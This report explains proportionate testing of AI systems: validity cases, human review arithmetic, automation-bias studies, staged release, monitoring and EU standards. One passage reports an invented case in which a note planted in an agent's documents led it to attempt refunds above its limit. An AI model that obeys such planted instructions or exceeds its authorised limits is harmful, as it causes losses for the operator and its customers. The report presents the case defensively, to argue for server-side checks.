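Realistic tasks, private cases and careful grading cost money, so a regulator that demands them must be able to justify the expense. Under the EU's principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues explain how this principle could apply to evaluations of general-purpose AI models. The AI Act has set separate testing requirements for the most advanced of these models since August 2025.

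A suitable evaluation provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest that it should be realistic, specific to the risk, rigorous by the standards of measurement science, and sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences. A test that every model passes cannot detect such differences.

An evaluation is necessary only if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes staff time and computing costs, as well as intrusions such as access to confidential parts of a model. If a regulator plotted every available evaluation by how burdensome and how informative it is, the necessary ones would all lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which a more informative evaluation is always more burdensome.

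A regulator balances burden and benefit by choosing a point on the frontier. It would accept a heavier burden for a more dangerous model, and might ask less of a small company than of a large one. It should not require an evaluation whose burden clearly outweighs its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with the risk that criminals use a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's real work but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, and more kinds of flaws, and seems to be the most expensive. All three are on the frontier, so a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and move on to the others only if it needed more confidence about the risk.

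The method is less exact than the word "frontier" suggests. There may be no single scale of effectiveness, because one evaluation may reveal more about how a model finds flaws and another more about how it exploits them. Mougan and colleagues accept that comparing evaluations takes judgement, and they rank the three tests by their design, without measuring how informative each one is.

Much of this also applies to a buyer with a single use in mind, such as a furniture retailer, even though proportionality binds public authorities rather than private businesses. Such a buyer can more easily make a test realistic because it knows who will use the system and for what. Comparing the burdens of different tests is also useful, because the more informative test is sometimes the less burdensome one, as when the retailer uses its own emails.

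Testing in stages also works, although here a tool moves on to the harder test after passing the easier one rather than failing it. The benefits agency could first compare the fraud tool with random selection on a few hundred old cases, and pay for an audit of randomly chosen applications only if the tool did better. Testing in stages doesn't make it easier for a bad tool to pass, as long as every tool has to pass the final stage.

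The allowance for small companies applies less well to small hospitals. A missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in a small hospital as in a large one, so the small hospital needs equally strong evidence. A hospital that can't afford a proper test could share one with similar hospitals or do without the alert.

### A case for each claim

A decision usually depends on several claims, and good evidence for one can distract from the lack of evidence for another. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "validity case" before they rely on AI in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or opportunities. For each claim, the institution explains what the claim means, what evidence supports it, what could undermine that evidence, and why the evidence applies to the people and setting involved. The institution also states what use the evidence justifies, who will answer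 challenges, and which changes would require a new assessment.

An assessor then reaches one of four findings on each claim:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reword or withdraw it.
- The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak. The institution must collect more, narrow the use or wait.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and the institution may use the system only within those limits.
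- The evidence contradicts the claim. The institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

Suppose the benefits agency has excellent evidence that high scores predict overpayments among people it has already investigated. This supports a claim about those people, but the agency still needs the random audit before it can claim that the tool works equally well for all applicants. It should drop the claim that a high score is a sign of dishonesty, because an overpayment may be due to a confusing form.

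Mukundan and colleagues don't average the claims, so the first can't make up for weaknesses in the others. Ali and colleagues' matrix for deciding how much to test does use an average, which is its weakness. Caban suggests multiplying instead. If the tasks, the simulated users and the grading are 70, 80 and 75 per cent valid, the whole test is at most 42 per cent valid, compared with an average of 75. Multiplying is stricter, but Caban presents it as a rule of thumb, and the agency couldn't tell from the 42 per cent which part to fix.

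A rule against averaging could block every tool, since all evidence has some weak point. The validity case partly avoids this because a weakness can lead to a narrower use instead of a ban. But the proposal sets no fixed standard for how much evidence is enough, so an agency that wants the tool may judge its own evidence generously. Mukundan and colleagues recommend independent assessors where the consequences are severe, and warn that a completed form is no assurance by itself. Whether validity cases lead to better decisions is still unknown.

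A furniture retailer doesn't need a formal validity case to route its emails, because several of the faults hardly matter there:

| Fault | Routing furniture emails | Sepsis alerts and fraud checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks unlike the real task | Serious, but a sample of the shop's own emails fixes it | Serious, because old records may leave out the people who matter most |
| Test items seen in training | Minor if the emails are private and recent | Serious if the supplier tested on records it also used to build the tool |
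| Sensitivity to wording | Minor if the sample contains ordinary customer emails | Serious if the tool reads free text, such as clinical notes; minor if it reads only numbers |
| Unreliable graders | Minor, because staff know which team should have received the email | Serious, because experts may disagree about who had sepsis or what counts as fraud |
| Recognising a test | Minor, because the tool only picks a team | Minor for a fixed formula; serious if a language model gives advice or takes actions |

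## Adding safeguards where testing falls short

When tests can't support the confidence that a use requires, an organisation can test more, give up the use, or add a safeguard. A safeguard is a measure outside the model that reduces the harm of its errors. Suppose the furniture retailer wants its email tool to close messages labelled "no reply needed", and will tolerate wrongly closing 0.4 per cent of them, but its tests only support a wrong-label rate below 2 per cent. A safeguard that stops four out of five wrong labels from taking effect would bring the rate of wrong closures below 0.4 per cent (2 × 0.2 = 0.4).

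The retailer then needs evidence about the safeguard as well as the tool. If each is tested at the 95 per cent confidence level, the confidence level of the combined claim could be as low as 90 per cent, because either test could have given a wrong result.

### Narrowing what the system handles

The easiest safeguard is usually to keep the system away from cases it hasn't been shown to handle. The retailer could let the tool close only automatic delivery confirmations, which would reduce errors and the variety of emails the tests have to cover. This restriction fails when excluded cases get in anyway. For example, a filter that looks for the word "injury" won't stop an email about a bookcase that "came down on" a child. Limiting a tool to trained users fails similarly once they share a login with untrained colleagues.

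Ordinary software should enforce such limits, because a model may not follow its instructions. Srivastava illustrates this in R-BED with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 trials, a note planted among the agent's documents led it to attempt a refund above its limit. The company then added a check on its own server. The agent still attempted oversized refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts went through. By the zero-failure rule, 60 attempts without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

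A system can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person when it is unsure. This works only if the cases it is unsure about are the ones it gets wrong, since nobody reviews a confident mistake. Accuracy figures don't measure how well a system recognises its own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the second 29.6 per cent. At 2,000 emails a week, the retailer's staff would have to read 192 more emails with the first system.

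### The arithmetic of human review

If a person checks every output, the harmful errors that get through are

error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

If a tool has a 2 per cent error rate and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, 0.4 per cent of outputs are still wrong after review. If the reviewers catch only 30 per cent, 1.4 per cent are still wrong. To reach 0.4 per cent with the weaker reviewers, the retailer would need a tool with an error rate of about 0.57 per cent.

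Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct outputs, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls for measuring both the errors they catch and the errors they introduce. Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct outputs. The final error rate is 0.4 + 0.98 = 1.38 per cent, almost the same as the 1.4 per cent left by a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors and introduces none.

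The formula also tempts people to assume that halving the tool's error rate halves the errors that get through. That may be wrong, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who wants to minimise the total time that errors cost. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that escapes costs 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

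5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85 per cent.

Above that level, the worker lets 0.85 per cent of drafts through with an error, however good the tool is. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, the worker checks carefully and misses 8.5 per cent of the errors, but if only 2 per cent are wrong, the worker checks quickly and misses about 42 per cent. A better tool therefore saves time without making the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough not to check at all. Showing that it is that good, at 95 per cent confidence, would take 352 audited drafts without an error.

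The exact figures depend on simplified assumptions about how people search for errors, including that the worker knows the tool's true error rate. A worker who overestimates the tool would finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked short business briefs, each with nine figures. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. The test doesn't show whether people would respond as sharply.

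### How often people catch AI errors

Catching 80 per cent of errors seems optimistic. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

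Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

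Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Those offered sound advice from a chatbot scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

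The most detailed account of how checking fails comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't reveal, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 faults. They did some further checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Participants obtained evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases.

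This table applies three of these results to a tool with a 2 per cent error rate:

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians editing replies to patients | 33% | 1.3% |
| Radiologists, from least to most experienced | 20% to 46% | 1.6% to 1.1% |
| People checking an agent's code | 39% | 1.2% |

Real review could work better than it did in these three experiments, because staff who know their own customers may notice things that a stranger in a laboratory wouldn't. It could also work worse where errors are rarer. Between about a fifth and two thirds of the outputs in the experiments were wrong, whereas at a 2 per cent error rate a reviewer sees about 49 good outputs for every bad one. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct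 task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so that result is suggestive at best.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A form that has a large "approve" button and requires an explanation for every rejection is therefore a poor way to collect independent judgements.

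Some changes to the task help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make an answer easy to verify. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Half saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 per cent of faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

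Omissions are especially hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that a reviewer of a legal document can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing on the page points to a missing one. The reviewer would have to redo the work to find it. A caseworker who reads only a summary of a medical report has the same problem.

Automated reviewers share this weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Using several reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss 4 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but up to 20 per cent if they miss the same ones.

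### Testing the reviewers

An organisation that relies on human review should measure how well it works in its own workplace. R-BED gives credit for human oversight only after someone has planted known errors in the normal flow of work, at a realistic workload, and counted how many the reviewers caught and how many good outputs they rejected. The reviewers must also have the power to block the action.

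If reviewers catch all 14 planted errors, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 80 per cent of errors of that kind. But reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors would catch all 14 only 23 per cent of the time, so a fair test needs to include more errors and allow some misses. To keep a fake "no sepsis" result from reaching a real patient, the hospital would have to run the test in a simulation, although staff may be more alert there than on a real night shift.

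### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with few cases and expands if the results are good. It limits how many people an unexpected fault can affect and provides evidence from real use. The first stage is usually shadow mode, in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. This can show the error rate on real inputs without exposing anyone to the errors, but not whether staff will come to rely on the system.

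A successful pilot can mislead because the safeguards may not grow with the system. In an invented example from Srivastava's *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a refund system makes an unsafe payment attempt in 1 per cent of cases, and each one that goes through costs $200. Staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85 per cent of the unsafe attempts they see. The pilot handles 300 cases a day, so staff review everything and the expected loss is $32,850 a year. At 1,644 cases a day, staff can review only 36 per cent of cases and so stop only 31 per cent of unsafe attempts. The expected loss rises to $827,820 a year, about 25 times the pilot's loss on about five and a half times the volume.

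If the company required review of every case, the queue would grow by 1,044 cases a day. It could hire more reviewers or stop expanding at about 920 cases a day, where the expected loss reaches the $300,000 it will accept. Results from a pilot in which people approved every action shouldn't be used to justify letting the system act alone.

### Fallbacks and reversible decisions

A fallback is another way of doing the work if the system fails or someone switches it off. It shortens the time during which errors do harm. The retailer has an easy fallback because its staff can sort emails by hand. A hospital can fall back on its nurses' own routine for spotting sepsis, but they may get worse at it if they stop practising. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the experience people need when they have to step in. An occasional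 shift without the software would show whether the fallback still works. The organisation also has to name someone who can switch the system off without waiting for a meeting.

Making decisions reversible reduces the harm of each error rather than the number of errors. The retailer could keep closed emails in a folder for two weeks and reopen them if the customer writes again. The benefits agency could keep paying applicants until a caseworker has finished the investigation. Reversal fails if nobody learns of the error, or if the remedy comes too late. A household that receives its missing benefits three months late may already have lost its home. Checking payments after they have gone out may recover money but can't prevent the loss.

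### Monitoring after release

Staff notice some errors during their normal work, such as when a refund email arrives at the delivery desk or a nurse answers a sepsis alarm and finds a patient without sepsis. They are unlikely to notice an email that the tool wrongly closed or a fraudulent applicant that the fraud tool passed over, because nobody reviews those cases. An organisation can find these errors only by checking a random sample of the cases that the system treated as unremarkable.

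*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, shows the value of also reviewing cases that AI does not flag. Under one set of assumptions, AI flagged 80 per cent of the errors it could detect, and staff corrected 60 per cent of those. Seventeen jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 24 did when staff also gave other cases an ordinary review.

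Sampled audits are slow to detect change. Suppose the email tool's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, and the retailer audits 400 emails at a time, investigating if it finds 13 or more errors. This rule would detect the doubling about 81 per cent of the time, and raise a false alarm about 6 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. If the retailer audits 5 per cent of its 2,000 emails a week, checking 400 takes four weeks, during which the tool makes about 160 extra errors. To detect a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the retailer would have to audit about 8,000 emails, which would take a year and a half at the same pace.

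Audits, like tests, need a separate sample for each group. If the tool's error rate doubles only for customers who write in Polish, and they send 5 per cent of the emails, the overall error rate rises from 2 to just 2.1 per cent.

Noticing a failure isn't enough to prevent harm. Srivastava breaks containing a failure into three probabilities, each conditional on the previous step: that someone detects the failure, that they act in time, and that the action contains it. If the benefits agency detects 90 per cent of wrong selections, acts on half of those before payments stop, and succeeds in 80 per cent of those attempts, it contains only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of the failures. Detecting every wrong selection would raise that to only 40 per cent, so the agency needs to act faster.

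### When to reopen the decision

Approval applies to a particular system in a particular use, so certain changes should send the organisation back to its evidence:

- The supplier releases a new version of the model, or someone changes the prompt, the data source or the alert threshold.
- The system starts to serve a new population, such as a children's ward or customers in another country.
- People begin to use its output for a new purpose, which may also change its legal class.
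- Volume grows faster than the number of reviewers, or the number of reviewers falls.
- An audit, a complaint or an accident reveals a kind of failure that the tests didn't include.

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. R-BED offers a more economical approach. Each piece of evidence has an owner, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date, along with a list of the components it depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the component that changed:

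| Dependence on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Suppose the hospital has tested both how accurately its software recognises sepsis and how quickly nurses respond to an alert. Redesigning the alert screen doesn't affect the accuracy test, but it may invalidate the test of the nurses' response. A new model version may invalidate the accuracy test, but it wouldn't affect the response test unless it changed the number of alerts. The hospital's permission to use the software can last only as long as the evidence behind it is valid, and a claim with expired evidence counts as unresolved rather than safe.

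The idea is sensible, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it improves decisions or what the records would cost to maintain. The default review periods are illustrations. The table also has no rule for small patches that add up to a large change, and it works only if someone has listed the right dependencies. A furniture retailer could get most of the benefit by setting a calendar reminder and asking its supplier to announce updates.

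### Is it fair to test on the public?

One objection to staged release is that it turns members of the public into test subjects, often without telling them. Unlike patients in a drug trial, benefits applicants whose forms go through a pilot usually can't read about the risks and refuse.

People often argue that some failures appear only in use, and there is good evidence for a version of this claim. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers that look for omissions in clinical notes. In a test using planted omissions, the best checker caught 37 per cent of the faulty notes and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of the sound ones. On real notes, with the same settings, its false alarm rate rose to 44 per cent. More testing on planted omissions would not have predicted this increase.

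But the researchers discovered the problem using stored notes, without putting any patient at risk. Many failures that seem to require live use can be found with real data from shadow mode or old records. The remaining questions are mostly about how staff behave, such as whether nurses start ignoring alerts or caseworkers stop reading files. Simulations can reveal part of this, but staff may behave differently after six months with a system than after an afternoon. The reply is convincing for those questions, provided that the organisation has first learned what it can without exposing anyone to risk.

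Staged release is unacceptable when one failure could cause serious, irreversible harm and no tested safeguard would stop it from reaching a person. Starting with 5 per cent of cases exposes fewer people, but each of them faces the same risk. For high-consequence uses, R-BED likewise requires a control that blocks the route to harm as well as a limit on scale.

A pilot is also unacceptable if the organisation couldn't detect the harm in time to stop, or if the pilot is too small to answer the question. A fault that kills one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among 300 patients, so a pilot of that size designed to look for it would expose them to the risk and teach the organisation almost nothing. Where people can't refuse to take part, as with public benefits, the agency should at least tell them about the pilot, give them a quick way to challenge a decision, and bear the cost of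 its mistakes.

These conditions still allow some trials in dangerous settings. If nurses continue their normal sepsis checks and the software can only prompt additional ones, a missed alert leaves the patient with roughly the care they would have had anyway. The trial is much harder to defend if the hospital cuts those checks to save time.

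## Narrow, low-stakes uses: when limited tests are enough

For some AI tools, a day of testing is enough. A short test can justify using a tool if five conditions hold:

- The inputs are bounded, so a modest sample can cover the kinds of case the tool will meet.
- Someone can check whether each output is right.
- People notice errors in the course of their normal work and can undo them before they do harm.
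- Each error costs little, and so do all the errors together.
- No rare class of cases has much worse consequences than the rest.

A small test is trustworthy when a tool takes a limited range of inputs and testers can check its answers. If customers can ask the tool anything, 400 cases cover very little of what they will ask, and if nobody can agree on the right answer, testers can't count the failures.

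When a tool's errors are visible, reversible and minor, approving it by mistake does little harm. Suppose the furniture retailer approves its email tool because it misrouted fewer than 5 per cent of emails in a test, but the result was lucky and the true rate is 10 per cent. At 2,000 emails a week, 200 go to the wrong team instead of 100. If each takes three minutes to redirect, staff spend five extra hours a week on them. They would probably complain within a fortnight, after about ten wasted hours. Testing 4,000 emails instead of 400 would take another 60 hours at a minute each, which is more time than it would be likely to save.

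That calculation doesn't work if errors go unnoticed, because losses can then continue indefinitely. It also doesn't work if a few errors are far worse than the rest, because the failure rate no longer indicates the harm. A tool that meets four of the conditions may therefore need much more testing than one that meets all five.

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, there are no right answers when a tool suggests names for a new sofa, but the tool hardly needs testing if a person picks a name from its list.

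### The retailer's decision

Suppose the retailer's staff misroute about 5 per cent of emails when they sort by hand. The retailer doesn't want the tool to do worse, so it sets a tolerated failure rate of 5 per cent and a confidence level of 95 per cent. It draws 400 recent emails at random. An employee spends about seven hours labelling each one with the right team, without seeing the tool's choice.

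The tool gets 10 of the 400 wrong, an observed failure rate of 2.5 per cent. The true rate could be higher, so the retailer calculates a one-sided upper bound, which is the rate *p* at which a tool would make 10 or fewer errors only 5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(400, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(400 − k) = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to 10.

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* emails from 400. The solution is about 4.2 per cent, which is below 5, so the tool passes. It would also have passed with 12 errors but not with 13. A tool with a true failure rate of 2.5 per cent would pass this test about 79 per cent of the time.

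The supplier's test, with 40 errors in 1,000 emails from similar shops, would have narrowly failed, with an upper bound of about 5.2 per cent. The retailer is right to give more weight to its own emails, but it should have decided to do so before seeing either result. The choice hardly matters here, because pooling the two tests gives 50 errors in 1,400 emails and an upper bound of about 4.5 per cent, which passes.

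Reports of dangerous products need a separate test. Suppose 1 email in 500 describes a hazard, such as a bookcase that fell on a child or a lamp that caught fire. A random sample of 400 emails has a 45 per cent chance of containing no such report. Misrouting every hazard report would add only 0.2 percentage points to a tool's overall failure rate, so the tool could still pass easily.

The retailer counts it as a failure if one of these reports doesn't reach the product safety team within a day, and tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent. Showing that the tool alone meets this limit takes 299 reports without a miss, or about 75 weeks of email at four reports a week. Searching the archive for words like "injury" would be quicker, but it would mostly find reports that are also easy for the tool to identify. Refund files, insurance claims and notes of phone calls are better places to start, because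 they lead back to emails however the customer worded them.

Suppose the retailer finds only 59 reports this way. It adds a simple rule that copies any email hinting at injury, fire or collapse to the safety team, whatever team the tool chooses. If the rule and the tool together miss none of the 59, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent. Staff in other teams will open the missed reports, and if they pass on at least four out of five to the safety team within the day, the share still missed falls below 1 per cent. The retailer can check how many reports staff pass on by planting invented ones in the wrong inboxes.

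| Decision | Claim it depends on | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route ordinary emails | Under 5% go to the wrong team | 10 errors in 400; upper bound 4.2% | Approve |
| Route safety reports | Under 1% fail to reach the safety team within a day | No misses in 59 reports, plus a test of whether staff forward them | Approve, with the extra rule |
| Close emails unread | Very few need a reply, and almost none reports a hazard | Too few safety reports, and no employee to catch a miss | Refuse |

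The retailer can turn on routing after perhaps a week of work, most of it on the safety reports. Closing emails without anyone reading them would remove the employee the second approval depends on.

### What an application-specific standard adds

Every shop that buys an email sorter has to repeat this work, because no agreed test exists. An application-specific standard would do most of it once. It would have five parts, illustrated here with invented entries:

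| Part | Example for sorting retail emails |
|---|---|
| Reference data | 5,000 labelled emails from 20 shops, including 299 safety reports, some kept secret from suppliers |
| Measure | Share of emails sent to the wrong team, with safety reports counted separately |
| Pass mark | Upper bound below 5% for ordinary emails; no missed safety reports |
| Operating conditions | Shops selling household goods, emails in English or German, and an employee who opens every email |
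| Retest rules | A new model version, language or set of teams |

Under such a standard, a small shop that could never have collected 299 safety reports itself could rely on a supplier's certificate, as long as the shop's use met the operating conditions. The shop could also compare suppliers, which is hard when each one chooses its own test.

A horizontal standard, which covers AI systems in general, can't supply these pass marks. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose horizontal standards that set shared methods, such as how to manage risks, what to document and which families of tests to run, and sector profiles that add the measures, operating conditions and thresholds for each kind of use. A clinical profile and a rail profile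 could use the same robustness tests with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

The shared layer must allow for variation in a model's outputs. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so two laboratories may never get identical results. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. A laboratory would take a baseline measurement under fixed settings, vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the results changed. The email tool could send the same email to different teams in different runs, as long as the total number of errors stayed within a stated range. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that providers publish a list of the functions they have tested and the interactions they haven't tested yet.

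The proposal is convincing as a division of labour, but Bisconti and Galisai argue for it without testing it, and their sample profiles contain no actual limits. They acknowledge that, when the work is divided, the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume that the other is checking a particular control.

Another difficulty is that someone has to write the profiles. Narrow uses are the easiest to standardise because their inputs are limited and their answers can be checked. But buyers can also test these uses most easily themselves, and regulators have the least reason to pay for a standard, so the retailer may wait a long time for one.

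### The state of European standards

The EU's harmonised standards for the AI Act are still mostly unfinished. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October they agreed on exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

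The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development later that month, and there was no sign of a second by early December.

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) connects it to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard is "not specific to any sector", according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A supplier could therefore have an orderly quality system and still sell a sorter that misroutes a tenth of emails.

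Forthcoming standards will fill some of the gaps. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, reported 35 European AI standards in development in July 2026, including drafts on risk management, human oversight, bias, datasets and the evaluation of computer vision. The international standards on evaluating language systems and on testing AI in general were also unfinished. Several of these standards are deliberately written to apply to all sectors, such as the draft on logging in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

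Harmonised standards are voluntary for every provider. The legal requirements they support won't apply to the furniture retailer's email tool, because it is not high-risk, but its supplier may still find useful methods in the standards. The hospital and the benefits agency will need the standards more, but a horizontal standard is unlikely to set an acceptable rate of missed sepsis cases or wrongly selected applicants.

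### How a weak standard gives false comfort

A weak standard can leave a buyer worse off than no standard if the buyer relies on it instead of running a better test. If the standard's test passes most unsound email sorters, a certificate is useful only for making a shortlist. A retailer that treats the certificate as proof that a sorter is sound will skip the seven hours of labelling that would have revealed much more.

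Tools certified under a shared standard can also have the same undetected weaknesses. If the reference emails contain no safety reports, every certified tool may handle such reports poorly, and 200 shops may adopt these tools in the same year. When each shop runs its own test, at least some are likely to notice the problem.

The legal effect of a harmonised standard makes its weaknesses more serious. The European Commission says manufacturers that follow a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. Bisconti and Galisai are more cautious, saying that following the standard shifts the burden of proof but leaves the duty to comply in place. On either account, an authority that suspects a problem has to show that following the standard was not enough.

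Outsiders can't easily judge whether these standards are weak. In an inquiry into how CEN and CENELEC develop them, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how the Commission would handle deficient standards and whether it might replace them with its own "common specifications". The Commission had told the complainant that it could not share the drafting committee's minutes widely because of data protection and copyright. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman calls for more openness. The minutes could show who had argued for a lenient requirement, though they wouldn't prove that a standard was good.

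### Testing without a standard

Organisations that can't wait for a standard have to design their own tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations did this for generative AI applications they had built or deployed. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought them together with 16 specialist testing firms in early 2025. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five for the public, and in 12 of the 17 a person was involved in the workflow. Almost all were already in use, so most of the tests came too late to inform the decision to launch.

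Most organisations worried about inaccurate answers, breaches of laws or internal rules, and offensive or harmful content. They seldom used public benchmarks, except to test for harmful content, and usually had to create test data for the particular use:

- For a bank's tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, testers measured how often the drafts invented or contradicted facts, and how similar they were when the inputs stayed the same.
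- For Changi Airport's chatbot, they measured how many of the requests it refused were ones it should have answered. They also invented types of traveller and generated unusual questions for each.
- For a road safety chatbot, a language model wrote test questions from the document on which the chatbot based its answers.
- For a customer service chatbot used by Malaysian utilities and public bodies, testers tried to provoke remarks that would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities.

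The Malaysian chatbot shows that an ordinary use can still produce rare but serious errors. Most customers presumably ask about bills, so a random sample of their questions might never trigger an offensive reply.

The most common difficulty was finding or generating suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 applications. Slow or limited access to the application was a problem for five, confidentiality or security for five, getting time from experts for four, and results that changed between runs for three. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases because they had spent so long deciding what to test and how. Many projects needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

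A few hundred cases can be enough for a low-stakes use, and testing takes much less work when each case has a right answer that can be checked. The retailer can label 400 emails in a day because each email has one right team. The pilot's testers often had to work out what a good summary or answer looked like before they could count anything, and 13 or 14 of the 17 applications needed human review.

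The pilot's organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how testers worked, but not whether the applications were any good or whether the tests found the faults that mattered. Its report also contains an error that could mislead a buyer. The co-founder of a testing firm writes in a guest article that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence, but the zero-failure rule gives about 92,000. A system with that failure rate would get through 10,000 prompts without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

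### Choosing a pass mark

IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) builds on the pilot. It rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to choose its own threshold before testing, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the result. For severe or irreversible harms, it recommends "hard-gates", which allow no failures in the test. Passing shows only that the developer has dealt with the listed cases, and IMDA warns that unlisted ones may still get through.

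Where no absolute limit exists, IMDA suggests comparing the application with something else:

| Compare with | Weakness as a pass mark |
|---|---|
| People who do the task now | Their error rate may be unknown, or too high |
| Similar applications | The whole market may be poor |
| The underlying model | It may never have been good at this task |
| The previous version | The previous version may have been inadequate |
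| A quick sample test | The tool's own performance sets the target |

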